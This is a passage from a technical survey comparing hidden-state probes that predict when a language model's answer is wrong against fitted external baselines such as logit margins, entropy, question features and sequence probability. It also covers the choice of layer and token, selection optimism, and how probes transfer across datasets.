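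Methods for the top right cell have existed since at least 2024. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) fits classifiers to labels in three settings: with hidden states, with only token probabilities and entropies, and with a second, open model that reads the question and answer. The third setting suits closed models, and it counts as external here because the hidden states come from the second model, not the one that answered. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) asks the model several yes-or-no questions about its own answer and records the probability of "yes" for each. It then fits the same kind of linear classifier as a probe, but to those probabilities instead of hidden states.

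### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues traced the source of a probe's lead on a task where Qwen3-0.6B had to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a negation. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states was right 89.8% of the time when tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

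This looks like knowledge that the model has but does not express. But before it writes a word, the model gives each possible token a logit, and the difference between two of these logits is also a score:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

A model that must pick the more probable of the two words answers YES when this margin is above zero and NO when it is below. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4.1, 3.6 and 3.0, and three invalid ones have 3.2, 2.5 and 1.9. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right for only the three valid conclusions. Yet the valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.9 changes the answers for the two lowest margins to NO, and five of the six answers are then right.

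The real margins behaved similarly. All 1,200 were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold, again holding out one logical structure at a time. The threshold was about 2.93 each time and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well, and this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid but no labels for individual conclusions.

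Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to about 82%. The AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the labels in the examples mainly corrected the threshold.

The probe's advantage was much smaller in the larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
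| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of the 8B model's replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin also avoids that problem.

The probe's lead at 8B is barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0189. The lead is smaller there partly because the baseline's score of 0.980 leaves little room for improvement. The probe still reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs by nearly half at 8B, from 2.0% to 1.1%, compared with a drop from 11.3% to 3.6% at 0.6B. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time. Its overall accuracy was only slightly higher than the model's (95.0%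 against 93.2%), because it also made mistakes where the model was right.

### How far the threshold explanation reaches

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence is strong for comparisons between a probe and the answers a model gives, but weaker for studies that compare AUROCs, because moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. P(True), when normalized over its two options, is σ(m) for the words "True" and "False", so it already ranks answers by this kind of margin. Orgad and colleagues included P(True) among their baselines, and on TriviaQA the probe still led by 0.11 at the exact answer, which a bad threshold can't explain.

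The fitted threshold also needs to be set again whenever the prompt changes. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and answer order. Accuracy was lower the further the margins were from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUROC varied much less. A threshold fitted for one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy with wordings whose margins had a similar average, but 63% to 75% where the averages differed by two standard deviations.

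In some prompts the margin ranked examples in the wrong order. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. Changing the threshold can't fix that, but reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.97. Platt scaling would reverse it automatically if fitted to labels from that prompt, so a baseline whose only fitted parameter is a threshold can badly understate how useful external information is.

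Some of the signal had little to do with logic. A probe reached 0.962 with the premises in the input and still reached 0.817 without them, probably because many false conclusions sound odd on their own. Villuri and colleagues therefore built a second task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to verify its final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct.

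On paths of two or three steps, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704. On paths of four to six steps, the scores were 0.538 and 0.581. The probe's lead of 0.118 on the short paths is larger than its lead of 0.076 on the logic task, so 0.076 is not an upper limit. A probe seems to gain most here when the model has worked out part of the answer but its output reflects little of it.

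Both tasks are synthetic and in English, with exact labels and one-word answers, and no model was larger than 8B. The margin may not come as close to the probe on ordinary questions.

### When the text gives the answer away

The result changed when Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves. They fitted a baseline to ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With correctness labels from keyword matching, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures, and the hidden-state probe had 0.856. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the baseline had 0.947 for the 4B model, and the probe had 0.818. Combining the probe with the baseline did no better than the baseline alone.

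These models usually failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, so an incomplete answer was a strong sign of a wrong one. Surface features therefore predict correctness better here than on trivia questions, where "Hartford" and "New Haven" look equally complete. Keyword labels make the problem worse because they partly depend on the answer's wording. A classifier can then learn the grading rule instead of correctness, and it may still do well on new structures graded by the same rule.

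*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests the idea on 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems. The baseline uses eleven features of the written reasoning, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how many sentences there are. Solutions to the same problem never appear in both the training and the test data. The AUROCs for predicting a correct final answer were:

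| Score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features, gradient boosting | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |

The probe led the stronger baseline by 0.035 and 0.036, with intervals well above zero. Both leads fell short of the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require before concluding that the probe used information from the hidden states. The probe would have passed against the logistic regression, which it led by 0.059 and 0.071. The result therefore depended on the type of classifier in the baseline, even though the features and labels were the same. A flexible baseline was appropriate because the probe is a four-layer neural network with more than 15 million parameters.

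Because of an extraction error, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions. This may have worsened the probe's results, but nobody has rerun the comparison with the correct positions.

In the same study, probes were also trained to find the step after which a failing solution could no longer be rescued, but they didn't beat a simple rule in any of ten runs. The rule has one fitted number and always picks a step at the same fraction of the solution's length. It came within two steps in 46.9% of 2,289 cases, while the probes averaged 46.3% under one training scheme and 45.2% under another. Averaging the five probes from the first scheme did give a small improvement over the rule.

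### Baselines from entropy and from the question

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared a probe with fitted baselines at predicting whether a model is sensitive to irrelevant details, rather than whether its answer is right. Each physics problem contains an irrelevant detail, such as the area of the laboratory floor in a question about kinetic energy, and comes in four versions that differ only in that detail. A model counted as sensitive to a problem if changing the detail lowered the probability of the correct answer by at least 39%.

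On 135 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had 0.727, one fitted to the words of the problem had 0.651, and self-consistency had 0.537. The probe led the entropy classifier by 0.033 (interval −0.074 to 0.141), so it is unclear which is better. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 10% of the stable problems, the entropy classifier missed 64% of the sensitive problems and the probe missed 71%, but the probe had a slightly better Brier score.

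Luck in choosing the layer could explain most of that lead. The 0.760 is the best score among 28 layers, and Mishra and colleagues note that their interval doesn't adjust for this. For 70 sensitive and 65 stable problems, the formula for selection optimism gives an excess of nearly 0.03 even if the layers' errors correlate at 0.9. The formula assumes that all layers are equally good, but these weren't, so the true excess is probably somewhat lower.

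The strong result for entropy also doesn't show that fitting on labels made a weak baseline strong. If entropy was the classifier's only input, fitting could at most have reversed its ranking, so the choice of entropy as the measure mattered more than the fitting. An untuned comparison that used only self-consistency would have shown the probe leading by 0.22.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, fitted baselines that don't use the model's output. They use the words of the question, simple features such as its length and any year it mentions, its subject area, and a human rating of how difficult it should be. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't use the answer either.

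On 784 factual questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "wrong" would give 70.0%, and the best baseline reached 80.0%. The question and its human difficulty rating were therefore enough to match most of the probe's gain over always guessing "wrong". The remaining 2.4 points are within the variation between test folds, and the probe's score is also the best of 29 layers. But a deployed system wouldn't have the human rating, and without it the best baseline falls to 77.9% and the probe's lead grows to 4.5 points.

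The probe did better at a different task, distinguishing questions the model would refuse from those it would answer confidently but wrongly, which Kazei calls confabulating. It beat the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. For Qwen, the probe's direction corresponded most strongly to variants of the word "as", and refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had apparently detected the opening the model was about to write. A baseline fitted to the probability of that first word, which is also external information, might do nearly as well, but none of Kazei's four baselines used it.

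On two standard trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe predicted correctness better than a baseline using only the question text, but the size of its lead depended on the model. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the lead was 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 24.9 and 21.3 for Llama. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Llama refuses many of these questions, and a refusal counts as not correct, but the probe still led by 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the refusals. Kazei suspects that Llama's larger lead comes from a stage of training that taught it to refuse questions it tended to get wrong. These results don't show how the probe would compare with Llama's own token probabilities.

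### Hidden states without labels

If probes owed their advantage to hidden states alone, methods that read hidden states without labels should also do well. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) tested several such methods with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model judged statements written by people or other models, so the labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model's own answer is right.

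CCS, short for contrast-consistent search, pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe so that the two probabilities of being true add up to one. This needs no answer key, but any feature that flips between a statement and its negation can meet the condition, even if it has nothing to do with truth. MIND creates its own training labels by checking whether a model's continuation of a Wikipedia article mentions the same names as the original. These are the accuracies, in percent, on three collections of statements:

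| Method | Labels | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | None | 85.4 | 63.7 | 60.2 |
| Asking it to reason first | None | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| CCS | None | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| MIND | Automatic name matching | 52.4 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
| IRIS | The model's stated confidence | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Probe on the same hidden states as IRIS | Correctness | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

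CCS and MIND did worse than simply asking the model, so access to hidden states wasn't enough to give them an advantage. The test did put MIND at a disadvantage, because MIND normally reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the text and here had to use another model's.

Srey and colleagues' method, IRIS, did better than asking the model. The model reasons about a statement and says how likely it is to be true. A small neural network then learns to predict that stated confidence from the hidden state at the end of the response. The network can outperform the confidence it learned from, probably because it has to find a pattern shared by many statements, so some random errors in individual ratings cancel out. Training the same kind of network on correctness labels instead added another 0.9, 6.2 and 9.4 points.

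Class imbalance may account for part of IRIS's lead on HaluEval2. On that collection's open-domain questions, IRIS and two probes trained on correctness labels all scored 93.2%, while the model scored 73.8% when asked directly. Three differently trained networks would be unlikely to get the same score unless they gave nearly every statement the same verdict. The model's answers also used its default threshold, which Villuri and colleagues found can be badly off. The only external methods here that used labels were two prompts with three worked examples. One asked for a direct verdict and scored 86.4%, 61.9% and 57.7%, and the other asked the model to reason first and scored 86.7%, 58.9% and 60.1%. Fitting the model's threshold on the labels would have made a stronger comparison.

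### What remains of the probe's lead

Most studies with fitted external baselines also report a simpler comparison, which gives a rough idea of how much the probe's lead shrinks. The figures for Xi and colleagues come from the earlier comparison of probes with stated confidence.

| Task and model | Simple comparison | Probe's lead | Fitted external baseline | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions, Qwen3-0.6B (Villuri and colleagues) | The model's answers | 40 points | Margin with one threshold | 9 points |
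| Sensitivity to details, Qwen2.5-7B (Mishra and colleagues) | Self-consistency | 0.223 AUROC | Entropy | 0.033 AUROC |
| Correctness, Qwen3-1.7B (Kazei) | Most common outcome | 12 points | Question features and difficulty | 2 points |
| Refusal or confabulation, Qwen3-1.7B (Kazei) | Most common outcome | 16 points | Words of the question | 7 points |
| Trivia, Qwen3-14B (Xi and colleagues) | Stated confidence | 0.123 AUROC | Surface features | 0.090 AUROC |
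| Trivia, Qwen3-14B (Xi and colleagues) | Stated confidence | 0.123 AUROC | Fine-tuned confidence | 0.035 AUROC |

The probe still leads in every row, though some of the leads could be due to chance, and in most rows the lead shrinks by more than half. The size of the remaining lead depends heavily on the information available to the baseline. In the trivia rows, which use the same probe and the same questions, the lead over surface features is more than twice as large as the lead over a model fine-tuned to state its confidence. A small lead over a strong baseline can therefore be better evidence for a probe than a large lead over a weak one.

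Even if the probe and the fitted baseline tie, they may use different information, and each may catch errors that the other misses. A more direct test is to add the probe to the baseline and see whether performance improves. In the study of mathematics solutions, adding the probe's score raised the text baseline's AUROC by 0.037 and 0.041. The combination was barely better than the probe alone, which suggests that the probe already captured most of the useful information in the text features. In the physics study, adding hidden states to a baseline with nine external measurements raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain narrowly included zero.

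The way the probe and the baseline are combined can affect the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried to predict whether a solution would be correct from its first 48 tokens. A classifier given 24,576 hidden-state values and a handful of surface features put almost no weight on the surface features, and it scored about the same as hidden states alone. Because the classifier hardly used the surface features, this result doesn't show that they are useless. Adding the probe's output to the baseline as a single number avoids this problem.

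The same study shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The hidden states added a lot to a baseline of token log-probabilities. Adding six features of the question to that baseline raised its AUROC to 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 of the hidden states alone, although combining the two still added about 0.05. Against a classifier that used only the words in those 48 tokens, with question difficulty included on both sides, the hidden states added only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. The word-based classifier was also at least as good as the probe at telling a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question, with 76% of 237 pairs correct against 71%.

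## Can the layer and token be fixed in advance?

Instead of searching for a readout, a researcher can choose one before seeing any labels from the task, such as "the layer nearest 0.44 of the model's depth, at the last token of the answer". Because there is only one candidate, the test score has no selection optimism. The researcher can also use the labels that would have gone into a validation set to help fit the probe. The risk is that the chosen readout is a poor one for this model and task.

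### What a fixed layer costs

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a depth of about 0.44 in advance for all three of their models. Counting from 0, that is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. They then probed ten depths to check the choice. In one task, the probe had to tell true from false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. In another, it read the last token of the prompt for a PopQA trivia question and predicted whether any of the model's six attempts would be correct. The AUROCs were:

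| Task | Model | One eighth of the depth | Fixed layer | Best of ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false answer | Llama | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| True or false answer | Qwen | 0.874 | 0.961 | 0.966 |
| True or false answer | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Correct answer within reach | Llama | 0.782 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Correct answer within reach | Qwen | 0.764 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Correct answer within reach | Gemma | 0.650 | 0.933 | 0.937 |

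The largest loss from fixing the layer was 0.006, and on a third task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, it was at most 0.003. These losses may be slightly overstated, because the last column gives the best of ten scores on the same data. The rule doesn't have to be precise, because the AUROC for each model and task varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth onward, though very early layers were much worse.

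With 200 balanced validation examples and an AUROC of 0.92, the difference in AUROC between two layers has a standard error of about 0.009, even if their errors correlate at 0.9. A loss of 0.006 would therefore be hard to recover by searching. When labels are scarce, a fixed layer could easily do as well as one chosen by a search.

Neither task involves judging an answer the model has just written. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested this on four short-answer datasets with three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Performance generally peaked at 40% to 45% of the model's depth, close to Sadeghi and Becker's choice. Moving two layers away from the selected layer lowered AUROC by a median of 0.005, and by less than 0.013 in nine cases out of ten. These detectors combine all the answer's tokens, so a single-token probe may be somewhat more sensitive to the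 choice of layer.

### One depth does not suit every model

Other studies found the best layer in quite different places. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, searched three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, arithmetic and medical questions. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) covers seven models, most of them small and old. The table also lists the layers Lee and colleagues selected for each model family.

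| Study | Model | Best layer, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, after the answer | Qwen3-0.6B, 8B, 32B | 0.68, 0.69, 0.89 |
| *Detection Without Correction* | GPT-2 Small | 0.09 |
| *Detection Without Correction* | Pythia-6.9B | 0.25 |
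| *Detection Without Correction* | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 |
| Fujikawa and Sato, long answers, last token | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94, 0.30, 0.60 |

Qwen2.5-7B appears twice, at 0.64 and 0.85, so knowing the model isn't enough to determine the best depth. But the table gives only the depth of the best layer, so it doesn't show how much worse a probe at 0.44 would have done. If performance is nearly flat across layers, the best layer can move a long way with almost no loss in performance, as it did across Di Cicco's random splits. Noise probably explains some of the spread for long answers too. Fujikawa and Sato's validation set for Mistral had only 160 wrong answers, so an AUROC near 0.62 has a standard error of at least 0.025.

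Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting back from the final layer instead. For probes applied after the answer, the best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end for all three sizes of Qwen3. But across their datasets, the distance ranged from 3 layers for medical questions to 15 for trivia, so this rule isn't clearly more stable.

They had fixed a depth of 0.6 for the untuned version of their own method, whereas Shi and colleagues used the middle layer. Together with 0.44, that makes three published defaults. Trying all three and citing the best would bring back some selection optimism. On 200 balanced examples with a true AUROC of 0.80, the formula gives an excess of about 0.03 if the errors are independent and 0.01 if they are correlated at 0.9.

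Reading several layers at once makes the choice of any one layer less important. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes detectors that flag incorrect words in a text. One random set of five attention and five feed-forward layers matched or beat the layers chosen by a heuristic on precision, recall and F1, which measure accuracy at a set threshold. The result is mixed, though, because the simplest detector's AUROC was 0.854 with the random layers and 0.900 with the heuristic's.

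### What each token convention needs

Choosing the token usually takes more care than choosing the layer. In Orgad and colleagues' trivia example, probing the exact answer instead of the last token raised AUROC by 0.14, far more than Sadeghi and Becker's probes lost from using a fixed layer.

The end of the question is the easiest position to find because finding it requires only the prompt. A probe there can flag a question before the model starts answering. But it gives every answer to that question the same score, so it can't tell good answers from bad ones.

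Using the last generated token requires a finished response and a rule for which token counts as last. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes the end-of-turn marker and any final full stop in preprocessing. Its prompts also fix the form of the answer, so the probe always reads the end of a number, a name or an option letter. Mrykhin and Malykh use the second-last token instead. Unless a paper states its rule, "last token" could mean punctuation in one study and part of the answer in another.

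To use the exact-answer token, a system must first find the answer within the response. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o for this step, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They found the extraction 96.6% accurate in a manual check. Like Orgad and colleagues, they exclude responses where the extraction fails. A long response that makes a dozen claims has no single exact-answer token.

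Luo and colleagues also tried other tokens when they tested whether a probe's prediction depends on information passing from the question to the answer. When they blocked that flow, some predictions changed a lot and others hardly at all. They saw the same split at the last token of the response, the token just before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer. This finding is about how the probes work, and it doesn't show that the three tokens give equally accurate probes.

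Reading the token just after the answer is a newer convention. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced the confidence a model later states to the line break that follows its answer. A system can read the hidden state at that line break by running the model on a follow-up prompt that contains the question and answer. Later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states, so the state is the same as during generation if the preceding text is the same. The answers in that work were short, and it would be less clear where the answer ends in a long response.

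In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a probe on this token to predict whether a model would endorse its own answer when asked to check it. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a classifier given the stated confidence, the token probabilities and whether the answer was correct. But the model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, so predicting its verdict is quite different from predicting correctness. The layer also differed between models, at 30 of 62 in Gemma and 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

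Kumaran and colleagues prefer the line break to the last answer token because the last answer token mixes the content of the answer with the model's evaluation of it. Separating the two matters for explaining how a model judges itself, but there is no reason to exclude the content when detecting wrong answers. In one direct comparison, among wrong answers that Gemma had endorsed, the line break was better at predicting whether the model would still change its answer, with an AUROC of 0.867 against about 0.795 for the last answer token.

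Averaging over the answer requires knowing only where it starts and ends and which tokens to leave out. In one dataset, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* removed chat-template tokens, which made up 53% of a training example, because they diluted the average.

The results for averaging vary with the length of the answer. In Sadeghi and Becker's true-or-false task, averaging gave an AUROC 0.007 to 0.016 lower than using the last token. On short answers, Fujikawa and Sato's averaging detector did better than a last-token probe on every dataset for their two smaller models, but worse on every dataset for the 70-billion-parameter one. On answers of up to 256 tokens, it did better for all three models, by 0.05 to 0.12. Their averaging detector is also a small neural network, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

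Averaging hidden states can also let a probe succeed for the wrong reason. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.91 for averaged states at layer 0, on reasoning that contained a planted wrong number. The model has done almost no processing at that layer, so the probe was probably detecting the planted text rather than the model's judgement. The study uses the last token for its main results.

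### Is a fixed readout really untuned?

Fixing the layer and token in advance removes the search on the current task, but the choice usually comes from an earlier search. Kumaran and colleagues took the line-break token from a study of the same model on the same trivia dataset. Luo and colleagues took the exact-answer token from Orgad and colleagues, and both groups tested it on TriviaQA. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* combines three layers that its author had picked in earlier work on the same model. Studies also reuse other settings, such as the regularization strength in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which comes from an earlier study of deception probes.

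This indirect tuning mostly gives the probe a real advantage rather than an inflated score. If a token did well in an earlier study partly by luck, that luck won't recur on new questions, though some of it can if the model and the test questions are the same. Knowing where the signal is still helps on new questions. Once the very early layers are ruled out, knowing which layer to use seems to help little, but knowing which token to use can help a great deal. A probe placed at the exact answer "without tuning" benefits from a finding that Orgad and colleagues made using tens of thousands of labelled answers.

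Fixing the layer and token in advance rules out tuning that choice as an explanation for a probe's lead. It doesn't remove the benefit of training, because the probe's weights still depend on labels from the task.

The corresponding rule for the baselines is to name one prompt and one sampling setting in advance. A paper might commit to a particular confidence question answered on a scale from 0 to 20, and to ten samples at a temperature of 1 with a stated rule for when two answers match.

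Both sides then follow the same rule, but it can lower the baselines' scores far more. In Luo and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, P(True) with a single prompt had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56 on four datasets, barely better than chance. The prompt may not suit this model, which is a base model not trained to follow instructions. The choice of token score mattered even more. On PopQA, the lowest logit in the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85 and the lowest probability had 0.61. Choosing the lowest probability in advance would have lowered the AUROC by 0.24, about forty times the largest loss Sadeghi and Becker found from fixing the layer. On another dataset, Natural Questions, the lowest probability was slightly better.

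Earlier studies should inform the baselines' settings as much as they inform the probe's. If the probe reads the token that earlier work found best, the token-probability score should use the prompt that produced the answer, and agreement should use eight samples rather than two if the budget allows.

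## What happens when the probe is tuned on one dataset and tested on another?

If a probe's training, validation and test questions all come from one dataset, the probe can score well by using clues that predict correct answers only in that dataset. Nested cross-validation can't reveal this because every fold contains the same clues, but testing on a different dataset can. Such a test is also closer to real use, where people's questions rarely match the labelled ones.

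*Knowing When Not to Answer* reports a large drop in performance between datasets, although its probes predict whether a question has an answer, not whether the model's answer is right. One of its datasets, SelfAware, mixes ordinary factual questions with ones nobody can settle, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Probes trained and tested on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995. But the two kinds of question came from different sources, and a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.94. When the researchers applied the SelfAware probes to math problems with a missing quantity, the AUROC was 0.46 to 0.57 across six models, which is close to chance. Removing the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict raised the AUROC in every model, and to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of them. The wording clues that helped on SelfAware apparently made the probes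 worse on math.

How much a probe's performance drops depends on how different the new data are from the training data. Researchers commonly test three levels of shift. In leave-one-out testing, the probe is trained on several datasets and tested on another. In same-task testing, it is trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same type, such as a second set of questions. In different-task testing, it might be trained on summaries of news articles and tested on answers to trivia questions.

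### ProbeDrift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a test framework called ProbeDrift around these levels and trained more than 2,000 probes with it. They wanted to settle whether probes transfer well, because papers had reported conflicting results. Among the earlier papers they surveyed, no two had used the same combination of new datasets, and 54% had tested only one type of shift.

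Each probe in the main experiments had 1,800 training examples, so probes trained on unfamiliar data had as many labels as those trained on familiar data. The most successful probe was a small four-layer neural network that took the model's middle-layer activations as input, averaged over the response tokens. The main baseline was sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities, which needs no labels.

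Stacey and colleagues grade answers on a continuous scale with AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with a reference answer. They therefore use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of AUROC. If a system rejects the answers it is least confident about, the average correctness of the remaining answers should rise. The PRR takes the area A under the curve of that average as more answers are rejected, and compares it with two reference curves:

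PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

The oracle always rejects the worst remaining answer. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose a method ranks four answers, from most to least confident, as right, wrong, right, wrong. Rejecting none, one, two and three answers, starting with the least confident, leaves accuracies of 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, which average 0.67. Random rejection averages 0.50, and the oracle averages 0.79. The PRR is (0.67 − 0.50) / (0.79 − 0.50), or 0.57 using unrounded averages. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so a gap in PRR is not directly comparable with a gap in AUROC.

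These are the PRRs on short answers, averaged over three question datasets, for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

| The probe's training data | Probe, Llama | Sequence probability, Llama | Probe, Gemma | Sequence probability, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Nine other datasets, both questions and summaries | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
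| One other question dataset | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Three summarization datasets | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| One summarization dataset | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

For Llama, the probe led by 0.06 when it was trained on the dataset it was tested on and trailed by 0.11 to 0.31 when it was trained on a different one. For Gemma, it trailed in every case. Sequence probability has the same score in every row because it doesn't use the training data. Its score does vary across the three test datasets, from 0.45 to 0.69 for Llama.

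The probe's scores don't fall steadily down the table. Training on MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions, worked less well than training on three sets of summaries, even though the task was nominally the same as in testing. With Llama, a probe trained on MedQuAD scored 0.46 on TriviaQA but only 0.03 on CoQA, where the questions are about a supplied passage. Datasets for nominally the same task can therefore differ greatly, and variety in the training data may matter as much as the type of task.

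The table comes from a single random seed, which seems to have given the Llama probe slightly higher scores than usual. On a smaller set of three test datasets, this seed gave 0.36 with one dataset left out and 0.30 on a different task, while the averages over five seeds were 0.31 and 0.22. Adding more labels from other datasets helped little. Quadrupling the training data raised the single-seed scores to 0.40 and 0.32, but doubling it lowered the different-task score to 0.17.

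### Is sequence probability a fair baseline?

Stacey and colleagues chose sequence probability as their main baseline after comparing nine unlabelled scores on the test datasets, so this time selection favoured the baseline. The effect is small, since the runner-up, a score that weighs sampled answers by their similarity, was about 0.005 behind when averaged over the two models. Semantic entropy reached 0.51 for Llama and 0.53 for Gemma, still well above every probe in the table that had been trained on other data.

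A bad choice of baseline would have mattered more. Perplexity, which averages over the tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities, scored 0.45 for Llama. Against it, the probe would have led by 0.18 on familiar data, roughly tied when one dataset was left out, and still lost after training on summaries. None of the nine baselines was verbalized confidence, so ProbeDrift can't show whether a transferred probe beats asking the model for its confidence.

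Newer and more complicated methods didn't solve the problem. Stacey and colleagues compared eleven trained methods with sequence probability on short answers, under four shifts and for two models. Only one of these 88 comparisons favoured the trained method, and that method itself used sequence probability. The scores were 0.59 and 0.57, and a single win that small could easily be luck.

They then combined the probe with sequence probability, giving the probe less weight the further an answer's hidden state is from the training data. If an answer is further away than 20% of the training examples, sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe 0.3. If it is further away than half of them, only sequence probability counts. For Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 with one dataset left out, better than either method alone. Under larger shifts it scored 0.57,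 the same as sequence probability. For Gemma with one dataset left out, it scored slightly worse than sequence probability (0.61 against 0.64). The combination uses ranks, so it needs the whole test set at once and can't score answers as they arrive.

Orgad and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their transfer tests. Their probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. When the skills differed, as with judging a review's sentiment, the probes did no better than scores computed from the model's logits, and sometimes did worse. These probes read the exact-answer token and often had 10,000 training questions, so the averaging and small training sets in ProbeDrift can't easily explain their poor transfer. The probe that led by 0.10 AUROC on TriviaQA had been trained on TriviaQA.

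Stacey and colleagues also looked at why transfer fails. They projected Llama's hidden states onto two directions chosen to predict correctness in the training data. Directions learned from TriviaQA gave predictions whose rank correlation with correctness was 0.60 on the training questions and 0.54 on new TriviaQA questions. Directions learned from summaries reached 0.55 on their own training data but only 0.27 on TriviaQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA still works there, so the hidden states do contain information about correctness, but along different directions from those learned on summaries.

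### Long answers and the choice of grader

On three datasets with longer answers, averaging about 37 words, the probe had a PRR of 0.32 for both Llama and Gemma when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. With any other training data, it scored between −0.05 and 0.12. Sequence probability scored −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, and the best of the nine scores that need no labels reached 0.10 for Llama and 0.07 for Gemma. On these datasets, the probe had a clear advantage when it had labels from the test dataset, and almost no method worked without them.

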